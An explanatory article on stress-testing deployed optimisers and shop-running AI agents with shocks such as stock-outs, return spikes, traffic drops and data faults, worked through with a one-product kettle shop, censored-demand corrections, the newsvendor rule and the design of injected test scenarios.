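# Stress-testing deployed optimisers with unusual inputs

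## What is being tested, and what counts as a shock?

Shops, warehouses and websites leave many repeated decisions to software, such as how much stock to order, what price to show and how much to bid for an advertisement. Stress-testing this software means giving it an unusual event and recording what it does next. In one of the simplest tests, an engineer tells a shop's ordering software that a shelf is empty and records its next ten orders. The software may place one larger order and then return to its usual quantity, quadruple its orders and keep them at that level until the warehouse overflows, or order exactly as it would have on any other day.

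The tester can't tell from the ten orders alone which of these is right, because that depends on whether the shelf is really empty or a scanner has failed, why the shelf is empty if it is, how long a delivery takes, and whether customers still want the product. So the tester needs a precise account of the event as well as a record of the response.

### Deployed optimisers

A deployed optimiser is a system in use that repeatedly chooses actions (prices, orders, bids, rankings) to raise a measured score. It works in a loop. It receives observations, such as a shop's sales yesterday and its stock today, and a policy turns them into an action. The policy is a rule that people wrote or a learning algorithm fitted. The action changes something in the shop, and the optimiser receives a score some time later. The objective is the quantity the optimiser is built or told to maximise. It is misspecified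 if it omits or misweights something the optimiser's owner cares about. For example, an ordering system scored only on low storage costs would score highest by holding no stock.

The loop has delays, and its parts affect one another. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated shop for testing language models, an order arrives only after some days (the lead time), the choice of what to put on the shelf limits what customers can buy, sales lead to reviews and returns, and news events alter demand or supply. One day's action therefore affects what the optimiser observes on many later days. An optimiser that handles an event badly will soon have to deal with the results of its own mistake as well.

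Inventory optimisers are the oldest kind. Many follow a base-stock rule, which adds the stock on the shelf to the stock on order, then orders enough to reach a target. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a capped version that assumes a known, fixed lead time and cannot detect an order that the supplier has lost. If the lost shipment still counts as on order, the rule keeps ordering too little.

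Pricing optimisers change prices as demand changes. Advertising optimisers set bids in the auctions that decide which advertisements appear, and recommendation systems rank products for each visitor, usually to raise clicks or purchases. A bad bid can do harm within seconds, but the software can withdraw it about as fast, whereas a large purchase order, such as one for 4,000 kettles, is harder to cancel.

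Some deployed optimisers are agents, often built on a language model, that gather information and act over many steps. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) puts such agents in charge of a simulated online clothing shop, with 29 tools for pricing, stock, order fulfilment, returns and buying from suppliers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model $100,000, a corporate credit card and a physical shop in San Francisco to stress-test what it can and cannot handle. Unlike a fixed ordering rule, an agent can investigate before it acts, for example by looking up a supplier's profile. But in StoreBench nearly every tool call uses up one of a limited number of operations, so an agent that reads a report has fewer left for shipping orders.

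### One kettle, three shocks

A very small shop is enough to follow the arithmetic. It sells one product, a kettle, at £30, and each kettle costs the shop £18. It gets 5,000 visits and 100 orders a day, so one visit in fifty ends in a sale, and the day's margin is £1,200 before postage, advertising and returns. Suppose too that customers send back five kettles on an ordinary day. (Clothes come back much more often: the simulated shop in StoreBench opens with a return rate of 14.7%.)

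A shock is a sudden, unusual change in the conditions or data that an optimiser faces. The optimiser has access only to records of the world, and each of the three shocks below changes those records differently from how it changes the world itself.

In a stock-out, the shop has no kettles to sell, but about 100 people a day still want one. The records show 5,000 visits and no orders. Demand that goes unrecorded because a product is out of stock is called censored demand. Raghuvanshi and colleagues build it into their simulator, where an agent learns about demand only through its own sales. Censoring quickly makes simple forecasts too low. After three days without stock, a forecast that averages the last seven days of sales drops from 100 to 57, even though demand hasn't changed.

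A return spike starts with a problem in the product or its description, such as a faulty batch or a photograph that makes the kettle look bigger than it is. Returns rise from five a day to 20 while visits and orders look normal. Customers bought today's returned kettles a week or two ago, so more may already be on their way back. Each extra return costs the shop its £12 margin if it can resell the kettle, and £30 if it has to scrap it. Fifteen extra returns a day take between £180 and £450 out of the £1,200.

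In a traffic drop, fewer people reach the shop, perhaps because a search engine has moved it down the results. Those who arrive are as likely to buy as before, so when visits halve to 2,500, orders halve to 50.

The table gives the first day of each event. It also includes a broken visit counter, which looks like an event but isn't one. No optimiser has access to the last column.

| Day | Visits recorded | Orders recorded | Returns recorded | Kettles people wanted |
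|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Stock-out | 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Return spike | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Traffic drop | 2,500 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Broken visit counter | 2,500 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

### Noise, drift and data faults

Even when nothing unusual happens, the shop won't get exactly 100 orders every day. If each of 5,000 visitors buys independently with probability 0.02, the standard deviation of daily orders is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so roughly 19 days in 20 will have between 80 and 120 orders. An optimiser that changes its plans after a day with 88 orders is reacting to noise. A day with 50 orders is five standard deviations below the average, which is too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. Real shops vary more than this because weekends and weather affect many customers at once, so the normal range is wider and has to come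 from the shop's own history.

Drift is slow change. Suppose the kettle is going out of fashion and its daily orders fall by one each week. Even a weekly average varies by about four orders by chance, so the decline takes around two months to become noticeable. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of research on changing data, similarly notes that when change is gradual, the first instances from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

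That research uses the word "drift" more broadly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by a start point and an end point between which the joint distribution p(X, y) changes. X is what the system records about a case and y is the outcome, so for the kettle shop X might be where a visitor came from and y whether the visit ended in an order. If the two points coincide, the drift is "abrupt". A permanent stock-out would count as abrupt drift, since the chance of an order falls to zero overnight. For testing, it is clearer to keep "drift" for slow changes and to call sudden ones shocks, whether or not they last. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise from drift.

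The formal definition also misses changes in the number of visits to a shop. If visits halve evenly across every source, p(X, y) stays the same, because the mix of visitors and their chance of buying haven't changed. A drift detector that compares distributions visit by visit would therefore miss the loss of half the shop's trade.

A data fault is an error in measurement or reporting that looks like a shock although the world has not changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) classifies incorrect information in a data stream as "blips" or noise, separate from drift. That grouping is too coarse for a shop, because noise averages out over a week but the error from a broken counter does not.

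A data fault usually shows up as a disagreement between two records. In the real traffic drop, visits and orders fall together, and one visit in fifty still ends in a sale. With the broken counter, orders hold at 100 and the share of visits ending in a sale appears to double overnight, which is unlikely. Some data faults also affect real sales. Suppose the stock record reads zero while 300 kettles sit on the shelf. The website stops selling kettles, customers leave, and kettle sales fall to zero.

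### Why ordinary evaluation misses rare events

People usually judge an optimiser by running it for a while and averaging its score. Suppose the kettle supplier fails about once in two years, and the automatic buyer handles it so badly that the shop loses £10,000 each time. A 30-day trial has about a 4% chance of including such a failure. Averaged over the full two years, the loss is £14 a day, while chance alone moves the daily margin by about £120. The average can be accurate and still not show the owner how well the buyer will handle a supplier failure.

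Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε random trials to be confident that a policy fails less often than a rate ε. This is because a policy that fails at rate ε gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/ε. One of their agents, which kept a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers could run it tens of thousands of times, see no fall, and call it safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out the same problem at a larger scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where a language model can look safe in a small beta test and still give a dangerous answer among billions of requests.

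Averages also don't show which tasks or conditions an agent fails on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. One way to address this, described in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), is to run each task under several disturbances and report the worst result alongside the mean. A buying agent that succeeds in nine conditions and fails in the tenth, the stock-out, has a mean success of 0.9 and a worst-case success of 0.

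Results from simulated shops suggest that this matters in practice. In StoreBench, Claude Fable 5 came second of seven models on the task meant to represent steady trading and sixth on a task with a silent crash in demand. Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth on the steady task and first on the crash task. The evidence is thin because each model ran each task only nine times, and even the steady task contains one scripted event. A single total can also mislead in another way. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran 18 models through a simulated year of retail, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

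Instead of waiting for a rare event, testers can cause one by injection, which means deliberately introducing a shock or data fault to observe the response. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now recommends injection to companies that build agents and warns them against testing only the "happy path" on which everything works. The idea has two older sources. Software engineers have long injected faults to exercise error-handling code that ordinary use rarely reaches, a practice called chaos engineering when done on live systems. Since the 2008 crisis, bank regulators have also run financial stress tests, such as an American scenario of 2012 that combined 13% unemployment with a halving of share prices. Those regulators mostly work out whether a bank's capital would last, whereas someone testing an optimiser watches what its policy does.

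### The three outcomes

Testers classify an optimiser's behaviour by comparing it with a reference response, which is what a well-informed policy with the right objective would do in the same situation. In the empty-shelf example, suppose the reference response is one larger order to rebuild the stock, followed by a return to about 100 kettles a day. An optimiser that does roughly this has made a sensible adjustment. Over-reaction is a larger or longer adjustment than the reference response. For example, ten orders of 400 would bring in 4,000 kettles when ten days' demand is only 1,000, leaving £54,000 tied up in the surplus. Neglect is little or no adjustment when the reference response includes one, as when the buyer places ten orders of 100 and never rebuilds its reserve.

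Some responses fit two labels. If a buyer cuts its orders to 57 because three days of zero sales lowered its forecast, it has neglected the stock record and over-reacted to the sales record.

Much of the research on agents defines robustness by how little performance changes under disturbance, rather than by whether the agent visibly adapts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes robustness as success under perturbation, and its main varieties as forms of invariance. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by making tool calls fail with probability 0.2 and dividing the success rate under those faults by the ordinary success rate. Most of the models they tested scored near the maximum. But a failed tool call usually produces an error or a malformed reply, and the agent can try again. A broken visit counter is harder to detect because it produces a plausible number.

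With that counter, the reference response is to keep ordering 100 kettles a day. An optimiser that does so may have compared visits with customer orders and disregarded the counter, or it may be repeating the same order whatever the records contain. Its ten orders are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a real traffic drop, in which visits and customer orders fall together.

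## What should an optimiser do when stock runs out, returns jump or traffic falls?

The right response to a shock depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The kettle shop loses £12 of margin each time a customer wants a kettle and it has none, but perhaps only £1 for each unsold kettle it stores overnight. It should therefore stock more kettles than it expects to sell and be slow to cut its orders after a quiet day. A strawberry shop should do the opposite, because unsold strawberries rot.

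### How much stock the costs justify

The newsvendor rule turns these costs into a stock level. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the morning's papers before knowing the day's demand. Let p be the profit the shop misses when it is one kettle short, and h the cost of one kettle left over at the end of the day. Suppose the shop has S kettles and is considering one more. The extra kettle earns p if more than S people want one, and costs h if S or fewer do. Adding kettles therefore pays until the chance that demand is S or less reaches p/(p + h), which is called the critical fractile. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) describes the best stock level as a critical quantile of demand.

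For the kettle shop, p is £12 and h is £1, so the critical fractile is 12/13, or about 0.92. Daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so a stock of 114 is enough on 92 days in 100. If kettles spoiled overnight, the shop would lose the full £18 it paid for each leftover. The fractile would drop to 12/30, or 0.4, and the right stock would be about 97, even with the same demand.

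Not every optimiser responds much to these costs. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* measured the share of periods that different buyers ended with stock left over, which should rise with the critical fractile. When the fractile went from 0.50 to 0.95, that share rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for a fixed ordering rule, but only from 0.74 to 0.76 when Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, placed the orders alone. A buyer this insensitive to costs would hold roughly the same reserve of perishable goods as of durable ones. Delivery delays prevented the shares from matching the fractile exactly, so the size of the rise is more informative than the level.

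### When stock runs out

The newsvendor rule needs the distribution of demand, but stock-outs censor a shop's sales records. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) point out in *The Data Debt of Stockouts* that a sell-out shows that demand reached the stock level, but not how far it exceeded that level.

Shops often sell out of products. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides hourly records from 898 grocery stores in 18 Chinese cities. The stock-out rate was usually below 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking but reached 26% by 8 p.m., so evening sales understated demand the most.

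A buyer that treats sales as demand can turn one short delivery into a permanent loss of sales. Suppose a buyer stocks each day the average of the last five days' recorded sales, 100 people want a kettle every day, and unsold kettles don't carry over. The buyer stocks 100 a day until a lorry brings only 60, and all 60 sell. The next day's stock is (100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 60)/5 = 92. All 92 sell too, because 100 people still want one, and the next two orders are 90.4 and 88.5.

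The orders don't recover when the 60 drops out of the five-day window, because by then the other four figures are also too low. They dip to 83.4, rise a little and settle at 86.7, which costs the shop £160 of margin a day for as long as the buyer runs. The permanent drop in orders is one third of the original shortfall of 40, and would be a quarter with a seven-day window. A second short delivery would lower the orders further.

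Demand that varies from day to day makes this worse. Suppose demand averages 100 kettles a day with a standard deviation of 10, and the shop stocks 100. Its sales records capture all the demand on quiet days but show only 100 on busy days. Average recorded sales are therefore about 96, and the buyer's orders drift downwards even without a shock. Waiting for more data won't help once every day is a sell-out. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves that if every recorded sale equals a fixed stock level, no method can tell demand at exactly that level from higher demand, however many days of records it has.

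Airlines have a related problem, the spiral-down effect, which Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analyse in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. An airline reserves some seats for full-fare passengers and sells the rest cheaply. Some passengers would pay the full fare but take a cheap seat if there is one. When the airline releases more cheap seats, its full-fare sales fall, its forecast of full-fare demand falls with them, and it reserves fewer full-fare seats on the next flight.

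Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier paper of the same title, work through an example of a flight with 100 seats on which a cheap ticket costs 70% of the full fare. The best policy reserves 95 seats. A manager who overlooks the flexible passengers would calculate 70, which is wrong but does limited harm. The manager does more harm by repeatedly updating the forecast from actual sales, because the number of reserved seats then falls flight after flight from 100 to the worst possible value.

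The kettle buyer's problem only resembles the airline's, because the kettle buyer's customers find an empty shelf, not a cheaper kettle. A complete record of everyone who wanted a kettle would fix the buyer's problem, but in the airline model, even a count that includes passengers who arrive after the plane is full still depends on how many seats the airline reserved.

### Correcting for the sales that nobody recorded

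The buyer should treat sales on a sold-out day as a lower bound on demand. The simplest way to do this is to leave the day with 60 kettles out of its average and order 100 the next morning. That works here because the short delivery was unrelated to how many customers came. But most sell-outs happen on busy days. Wang and colleagues found more stock-outs when discounts were deeper and when rain sent shoppers online. A buyer that leaves such days out discards its evidence of high demand. If demand varies around 100 and the shop stocks 100, sales on the days that don't sell out average only 92, which is a worse estimate of demand than the 96 it would get by averaging sales on all days.

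The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis, avoids this by keeping the sold-out day and moving its weight to the days with higher sales. Suppose the shop sold 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 kettles on five days and ran out only on the day it sold 95. The plain average is 100. The estimator splits the sold-out day's one-fifth weight equally among the days with sales of 100, 105 and 110, which raises the average to 102.

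Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, analyse how well buyers do with this estimator. The estimator needs a record of which days sold out, and they note that retail forecasting systems commonly rely on sales totals without one. It also needs some days with higher sales. If every day sells out, the estimator has nowhere to move the weight, so their version puts it on the largest demand the shop thinks possible.

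A buyer can get out of that position by deliberately ordering too much. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the worst-case regret, which is the most a buyer's expected cost can exceed that of a buyer who knows the demand distribution. With 50 days of records, replacing one ordinary day with a day of deliberately high stock reduced the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. So an occasional outsized order may be sensible, even though it looks like an over-reaction.

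A shop can learn much of the same information from better records, at lower cost. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, found that for products sold in whole units, recording whether any sales were lost almost removes the need for such experiments. The time of the sell-out also helps. If the shop usually takes 60% of its orders by 4 p.m., and 60 kettles ran out at 4 p.m., then demand that day was probably about 100. Wang and colleagues used hourly stock records to estimate the missing demand, which reduced the average underestimate from 7.37% to nearly zero. They could check the method only by hiding sales from hours when stock was available, because nobody knows the true demand during a real stock-out. An online shop can also use its visit count. If 5,000 people look at a kettle page and one in fifty normally buys, about 100 of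 them wanted a kettle.

None of these corrections works if the buyer's stock levels depended on something missing from the records. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who stocks more when a private forecast predicts a busy day, so the well-stocked days are unrepresentative. In their example, demand each day is either zero or one. The log shows zero on 20% of days and one on another 20%, and demand is unknown on the remaining 60%. The true share of zero-demand days could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how much the unknown days are allowed to differ from the others. Whether ordering is the better choice changes across that range, and more days of the same log would not settle it. A tester running a simulation knows the true demand and can still write down a reference response, but it would be unfair to expect the optimiser to find that response from those records.

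### The order after a stock-out

The first order after a stock-out should be larger than usual, by an amount that depends on what the disappointed customers did. *Exploring the nonlinear dynamics of the lost-sales order-up-to policy* (Disney, Ponte and Wang, 2021) cites a 2003 survey of more than 70,000 shoppers. If a product were out of stock, 15% would wait, 31% would try another store, 45% would buy a substitute and 9% would give up.

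Suppose the kettle shop has been empty for three days, its supplier delivers overnight, and the survey figures apply. About 300 people wanted a kettle, and 45 of them are still waiting. The shop needs 100 kettles for ordinary demand, 45 for the people who waited and 14 for the reserve calculated with the newsvendor rule. The reference response is therefore one order of 159, followed by orders of about 100. Other surveys that Disney and colleagues cite put the share who wait between 6% and 20%, which would give a first order of between 132 and 174, so the shop should not order an extra 300 under any of these figures.

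Ordering as though all the missed demand were still there is the opposite mistake to the downward spiral, and it hurts suppliers too. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes how shortages lead customers to inflate their orders. Cisco, the network equipment maker, wrote off more than $2.5 billion of stock after retailers inflated theirs.

The shop should stop advertising the kettle as soon as it runs out. If 1,000 of the 5,000 daily visits come from adverts at 10p each, the shop is paying £100 a day for visitors who can't buy. When the new kettles arrive, it should restart the adverts at their old bids. Bidding software that counts the stock-out days as evidence about the advert will treat it as no longer leading to sales and bid too little for it, the same mistake the kettle buyer makes. Price hardly matters once the kettles are gone, but a higher price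 may make sense while the last few remain, since the shop will sell them all anyway.

### When returns jump

In a return spike, demand and stock can both be normal while the profit on each sale disappears. A kettle that the customer keeps earns the shop £12. One that comes back and can't be resold loses £24, which is the £18 the shop paid for it plus £6 of handling. If a fraction r of kettles come back, the average profit per sale is

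12(1 − r) − 24r = 12 − 36r.

At an ordinary return rate of 5%, the average profit per kettle sold is £10.20. It falls to £4.80 at the 20% rate in the return spike described earlier, and to zero when one kettle in three is returned. At 40%, the shop loses an average of £2.40 per kettle sold. If the shop can resell returned kettles, each return loses it only the handling cost and the original margin, so profit is 12 − 18r and the break-even return rate rises to two thirds. The optimiser needs data on the condition of returned kettles as well as their number.

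When returns jump, the optimiser should quickly lower its advertising bids. One visit in fifty ends in a sale, so a visit is worth about 20p to the shop at the ordinary return rate and just under 10p when 20% of kettles come back. Bids above that value lose money. Stock should fall only slightly at first. Putting the lower profit into the newsvendor rule reduces the daily stock from 113 kettles at a 5% return rate to 109 at 20% and 101 at 30%. An optimiser that barely changes its orders as returns climb to 30%, then stops buying once they pass one third, is responding correctly to the costs.

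Changing the price is a poor remedy. At a 40% return rate the shop would need to charge £34 to break even, assuming customers kept buying, and it would still be sending out faulty kettles. The shop should find the cause of the returns, then withdraw the batch or replace the misleading photograph.

An optimiser scored on gross sales has no incentive to respond to a jump in returns. If it sells a hundred kettles a day at £30 each, gross sales are £3,000 whether 5% or 40% of the kettles come back. Subtracting refunds from the score helps, but not enough. At the higher return rate, daily revenue after refunds falls from £2,850 to £1,800 but stays positive, so the optimiser would go on buying visits and shipping kettles at a loss. Its objective is still misspecified because it omits the cost of the goods and the handling.

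Even a correct score is late, because it can't count returns until they happen. Suppose a new batch has a 40% return rate and each faulty kettle comes back ten days after the sale. For ten days the shop records its usual profit of £1,020 a day while actually losing £240 a day. By the time the first 40 kettles come back, it has sold 1,000 from the bad batch, and its recorded profit is £12,600 higher than its true profit.

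Suppose the shop then switches to a sound batch. It will still receive 40 returns a day for the next ten days, all from sales made before the switch. A rule that divides today's returns by today's sales would calculate a return rate of 40% and withdraw good kettles. The reference response matches each return to the date and batch of the original sale, so it does not attribute the old batch's returns to the new one. It also does not assume that recent sales are final, because a kettle sold three days ago may still come back. These sales are again censored observations, which the Kaplan–Meier estimator can handle.

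### When traffic falls

The drop in traffic cuts orders from 100 to 50. A pricing rule based on the number of orders might then lower the price to win customers back, although the remaining visitors are as likely to buy as before. At £27 the shop earns £9 a kettle instead of £12, so it would need 67 orders to match the £600 it earns from 50 orders at the old price. The conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a sale, would have to rise from 2% to 2.7%.

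When traffic falls, there is a general reason to leave the price alone. Daily profit is visits times the conversion rate and the margin at a given price. Halving the visits halves the profit at every price, so the best price stays the same. This assumes that the remaining visitors resemble the ones who left and that unsold stock doesn't spoil. A shop with a large stock of strawberries, for example, may need to cut its price to sell them in time.

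A rule based on the conversion rate would correctly leave the kettle's price at £30, but it can go wrong when the mix of visitors changes. Suppose half of the 5,000 visits come from a search engine and convert at 1%, while the other half come from returning customers and convert at 3%. The overall rate rises from 2% to 3% if the search visits disappear, and falls to 1% if the returning customers do, even though neither group has become more or less keen to buy. The optimiser should therefore compare rates within each source of visits. It should also collect data for longer before changing the price, because the standard deviation of a day's conversion rate due to chance is 0.28 percentage points at 2,500 visits, up from 0.20 at 5,000.

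Advertising bids should also stay the same. Each visit is still worth 20p, so the most the shop should pay for one hasn't changed. The shop should check whether its adverts have stopped running, since a declined bank card would also halve its visits.

The reorder quantity does depend on the count. Suppose the supplier takes five days to deliver and the shop orders every evening. Its target for stock on the shelf plus stock on order must then cover six days of sales, which is 600 kettles if we ignore the reserve. If daily sales fall permanently from 100 to 50, the target drops to 300. The reference response is to order nothing for six days while the shop sells the surplus, then order 50 a day, even though stopping orders looks like an over-reaction to visits falling by half.

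### When the records are wrong

Before changing anything, the optimiser should check that the event happened. Payment records are a good way to do this because they come from a bank or card company and don't depend on the software that counts visits. The optimiser can also use them to check the conversion tag, the code on an order-confirmation page that reports each sale to an advertising platform. The table compares two real changes with two data faults.

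| Event | Visits counted | Orders reported by tag | Payments received | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Traffic drop | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | Lower the stock target if the drop will last |
| Fall in conversion | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | Check the price, page and checkout; lower the bids |
| Broken visit counter | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | Repair the counter and change nothing else |
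| Broken conversion tag | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | Repair the tag and hold the bids |

Bidding software that receives only visits and tagged orders cannot distinguish the broken tag from a real fall in conversion. It would calculate that a visit is worth 10p instead of 20p and halve its bids. The shop would then lose advertising auctions, so the data fault would cause a real fall in visits. The 100 payments reveal the fault on the first day, before the bids need to change. Some advertising platforms let a shop exclude the affected days from the data that their bidding software learns from.

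Payment records show that the shop lost sales, but not why. Payments could fall to 50 because the checkout page fails half the time or because a rival charges less. The tag and the payment records may also differ slightly on ordinary days, for instance because some browsers block the tag, so the optimiser should compare today's gap with the usual one.

Stock records need a similar check. Chen and Mersereau (2015), in *Analytics for Operational Visibility in the Retail Store*, review research on shops whose recorded stock is wrong, and find that careful analysis can partly replace expensive tracking equipment. Suppose a shop's record lists 300 kettles but the shelf is empty. Sales stop, and the ordering software buys no more because the record shows plenty in stock. If the shop normally sells 100 kettles a day, a day with no sales practically never happens by chance, so the software should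 alert staff to check the shelf at once. A product that sells one a day on average will have no sales on more than a third of days. Five such days in a row have less than a 1% chance of happening, so a check becomes worthwhile at that point.

### How long the shock will last

Once the optimiser confirms that the traffic drop is real, it still has to decide whether to lower its stock target from 600 to 300. If it keeps the target, it continues to replace what it sells, so its orders fall to 50 a day without any change of policy. If it lowers the target, it stops ordering.

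If the optimiser lowers the target immediately and the visitors come back on the fourth day, the orders it didn't place will leave the shop 150 kettles short a few days later, which costs £1,800 in lost margin. If it keeps the old target for three days and the drop turns out to be permanent, the shop will have 150 kettles too many, and keeping each in the warehouse for six extra days will cost £900 in total. Lowering the target at once is therefore better only if the chance that the drop will last is above two thirds. This threshold is the critical fractile again, with £12 for a missing kettle and £6 for an extra one. For a product with the same price and cost that spoiled overnight, the threshold would be 40%, and the shop should cut its orders much sooner.

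Tests on simulated demand show how hard it is to do well in both situations. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* scored buyers by their profit as a share of what they would have made by meeting all demand with no leftover stock. When demand rose steadily, Gemini 3 Flash ordering alone scored 0.75 and a fixed rule that averaged all past demand scored 0.63. The rule did better on temporary spikes and dips, scoring 0.65 against 0.60. It also did better when demand jumped to a higher level and stayed there, so speed of reaction doesn't fully explain the results. These buyers had an easier task than most shops, because they could see the true demand even when they had run out of stock.

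The cause of a shock is often the best clue to how long it will last. Returns from a faulty batch stop some time after the batch sells out, while returns caused by a misleading photograph continue until someone replaces it. If stock runs out because a lorry is late, the shop can wait, but if the supplier has gone bankrupt, it needs a new one. If the optimiser can't find the cause, it has to rely on how long past shocks lasted and how long this one has gone on. Suppose half of the shop's past traffic drops ended within three days and the other half lasted for months. On the first day, the chance that a drop will last for months is 50%, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the shop should keep its target of 600. By the fourth day, all the short drops would have ended, so it should lower the target to 300. During the first three days, the reference response matches that of a policy that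 ignores visits.

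## How are unusual inputs designed and injected?

To test how the kettle buyer handles a supplier failure, a tester can stop the lorries in a simulator, delete deliveries from the stock record, make the supplier's ordering service return an error, or send the buyer an email announcing a strike. All four are loosely "supplier failures", but they exercise different parts of the software, and the right response differs for each.

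### Where a shock can enter

The most complete test changes the simulated world. The tester empties the warehouse or halves the number of visitors, and the simulator calculates the effects on sales, stock and returns, including the later effects of the optimiser's own actions. This is the best way to test adaptation over the whole course of a shock, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulated customers never wait for an out-of-stock kettle, the right first order after a three-day stock-out is 114 kettles. A tester who assumes that customers do wait, and so expects an order of 159, will wrongly mark the buyer down for neglect.

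Alternatively, the tester can leave real conditions unchanged and alter the data feed, for example by halving the visit count while customers keep coming. This tests whether the optimiser detects a data fault, but not whether it can adapt, because the real conditions haven't changed. Some testers also alter old records and replay them to the optimiser, which avoids having to build a simulator. But replayed records don't change in response to what the optimiser does. If the buyer orders 4,000 kettles, the recorded stock next week is the same as if it had ordered none, so a replay is a fair test of the first decision only.

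Agents also receive information through tools, such as a stock lookup or a supplier's ordering service. A tester can make the lookup time out, cut a report in half, or return a false confirmation for a purchase order that never reached the supplier. These faults test whether the agent tries again, checks the reply or finds another way to complete the task. An agent that handles them well may still be bad at deciding how much stock to order.

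Skill at handling broken tools doesn't carry over to handling bad data either. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agent set-ups ten tests for each of twelve faults. On average they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it ran and returned poor data. Ten tests per fault is a small number, but the gap appeared for all four data faults.

The last place to inject unusual inputs is text, such as news and supplier messages. An email saying that the kettle factory has closed could arrive days before the shelf empties, so it tests whether an agent can prepare for a shock as well as react to one. Software that takes only numbers can't respond to it. The news events in RetailBench give an agent something real to prepare for. A tester should also include some false or trivial messages, because an agent that doubles its orders after every alarming email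 would do well on a test where every alarm is true.

### Shape, size and timing

A pulse lasts a day or so, a step begins suddenly and stays, and a ramp builds up gradually. Strictly, a ramp is drift rather than a shock, but testers inject it in the same way. A buyer that forecasts demand by averaging the last seven days of sales responds differently to each. If visits halve for one day, its forecast falls from 100 kettles to 93, stays there for a week and then recovers. If visits halve permanently, the forecast takes a week to reach 50. If orders fall by one a day, the forecast is about three kettles too high while the decline lasts.

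Testing only with pulses favours policies that react slowly, and most of all a policy that never reacts, while testing only with steps favours policies that react too readily. It is better to use both, and to make the pulse and the step identical on the first day. The optimiser then can't tell them apart from its input that evening, so any difference in its first response must come from chance or a leak in the test.

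Small shocks are hard to distinguish from noise. A 10% fall in visits reduces the kettle shop's orders by ten a day, which is one standard deviation. The buyer shouldn't react on the first day, but it should after nine days, when the average is three standard errors low. Running the same shock at 10%, 25% and 50% shows where the response starts. Very large shocks are less informative than they seem, because the simulator may be inaccurate in conditions far outside the data used to build it.

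A shock can also come too early or too late. If it arrives on the second day, the optimiser has no record of normal trade to compare it with. If it arrives five days before the run ends, an order placed in response won't be delivered in time to count, and customers won't yet have returned faulty kettles sold that week.

The damage a fault does can depend heavily on when it occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted messages between language-model agents working in teams. On one group of tasks, teams organised as a chain or a hierarchy still succeeded between 35% and 76% of the time when the deleted message carried a tool's result, but never when it carried the evidence for the final check.

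Two shocks that are harmless separately can cause harm when they happen together. Suppose a shop has 250 kettles on the shelf, sells 100 a day, and receives 100 more by lorry each morning. If the lorry fails to come for two days, the shop sells 200 and has 50 left. If visits double for two days and the lorries arrive, it sells 400 out of 450 and again has 50 left. If both happen at once, 400 people want kettles and the shop has only 250.

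The number of runs needed to test everything grows quickly. Three kinds of shock, each in three shapes, at three sizes and three times, make 81 tests. With 30 pairs of runs per test, that is 4,860 runs, not counting tests that combine shocks.

### The pieces must agree

Suppose a tester tries to simulate a stock-out of kettles by setting the stock record to zero, but leaves recorded sales at 100 a day. A shop with no kettles can't sell 100 of them, so the buyer should treat the stock record as unreliable rather than place an emergency order. This tests whether the buyer detects data faults. To test whether it adapts to a stock-out, the tester must also stop sales, keep visits going, and have some of the disappointed customers come back later.

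Banks have the same problem. Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, object to stress tests that move one market and hold the others still, since a 30% fall in American shares would also disturb bond yields, exchange rates and much else. Their method fixes one shock and fills in the most likely values of everything else from historical data. In its simplest version, which assumes that all the quantities follow a joint bell curve, the expected value of another quantity y when x is forced to the value s is

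E[y | x = s] = mean of y + (covariance of x and y / variance of x) × (s − mean of x).

For the kettle shop, let x be visits and y be orders. The ratio in brackets is 0.02, because every 50 extra visits bring one extra order. Forcing visits down to 2,500 gives 100 + 0.02 × (2,500 − 5,000) = 50 orders, which is correct.

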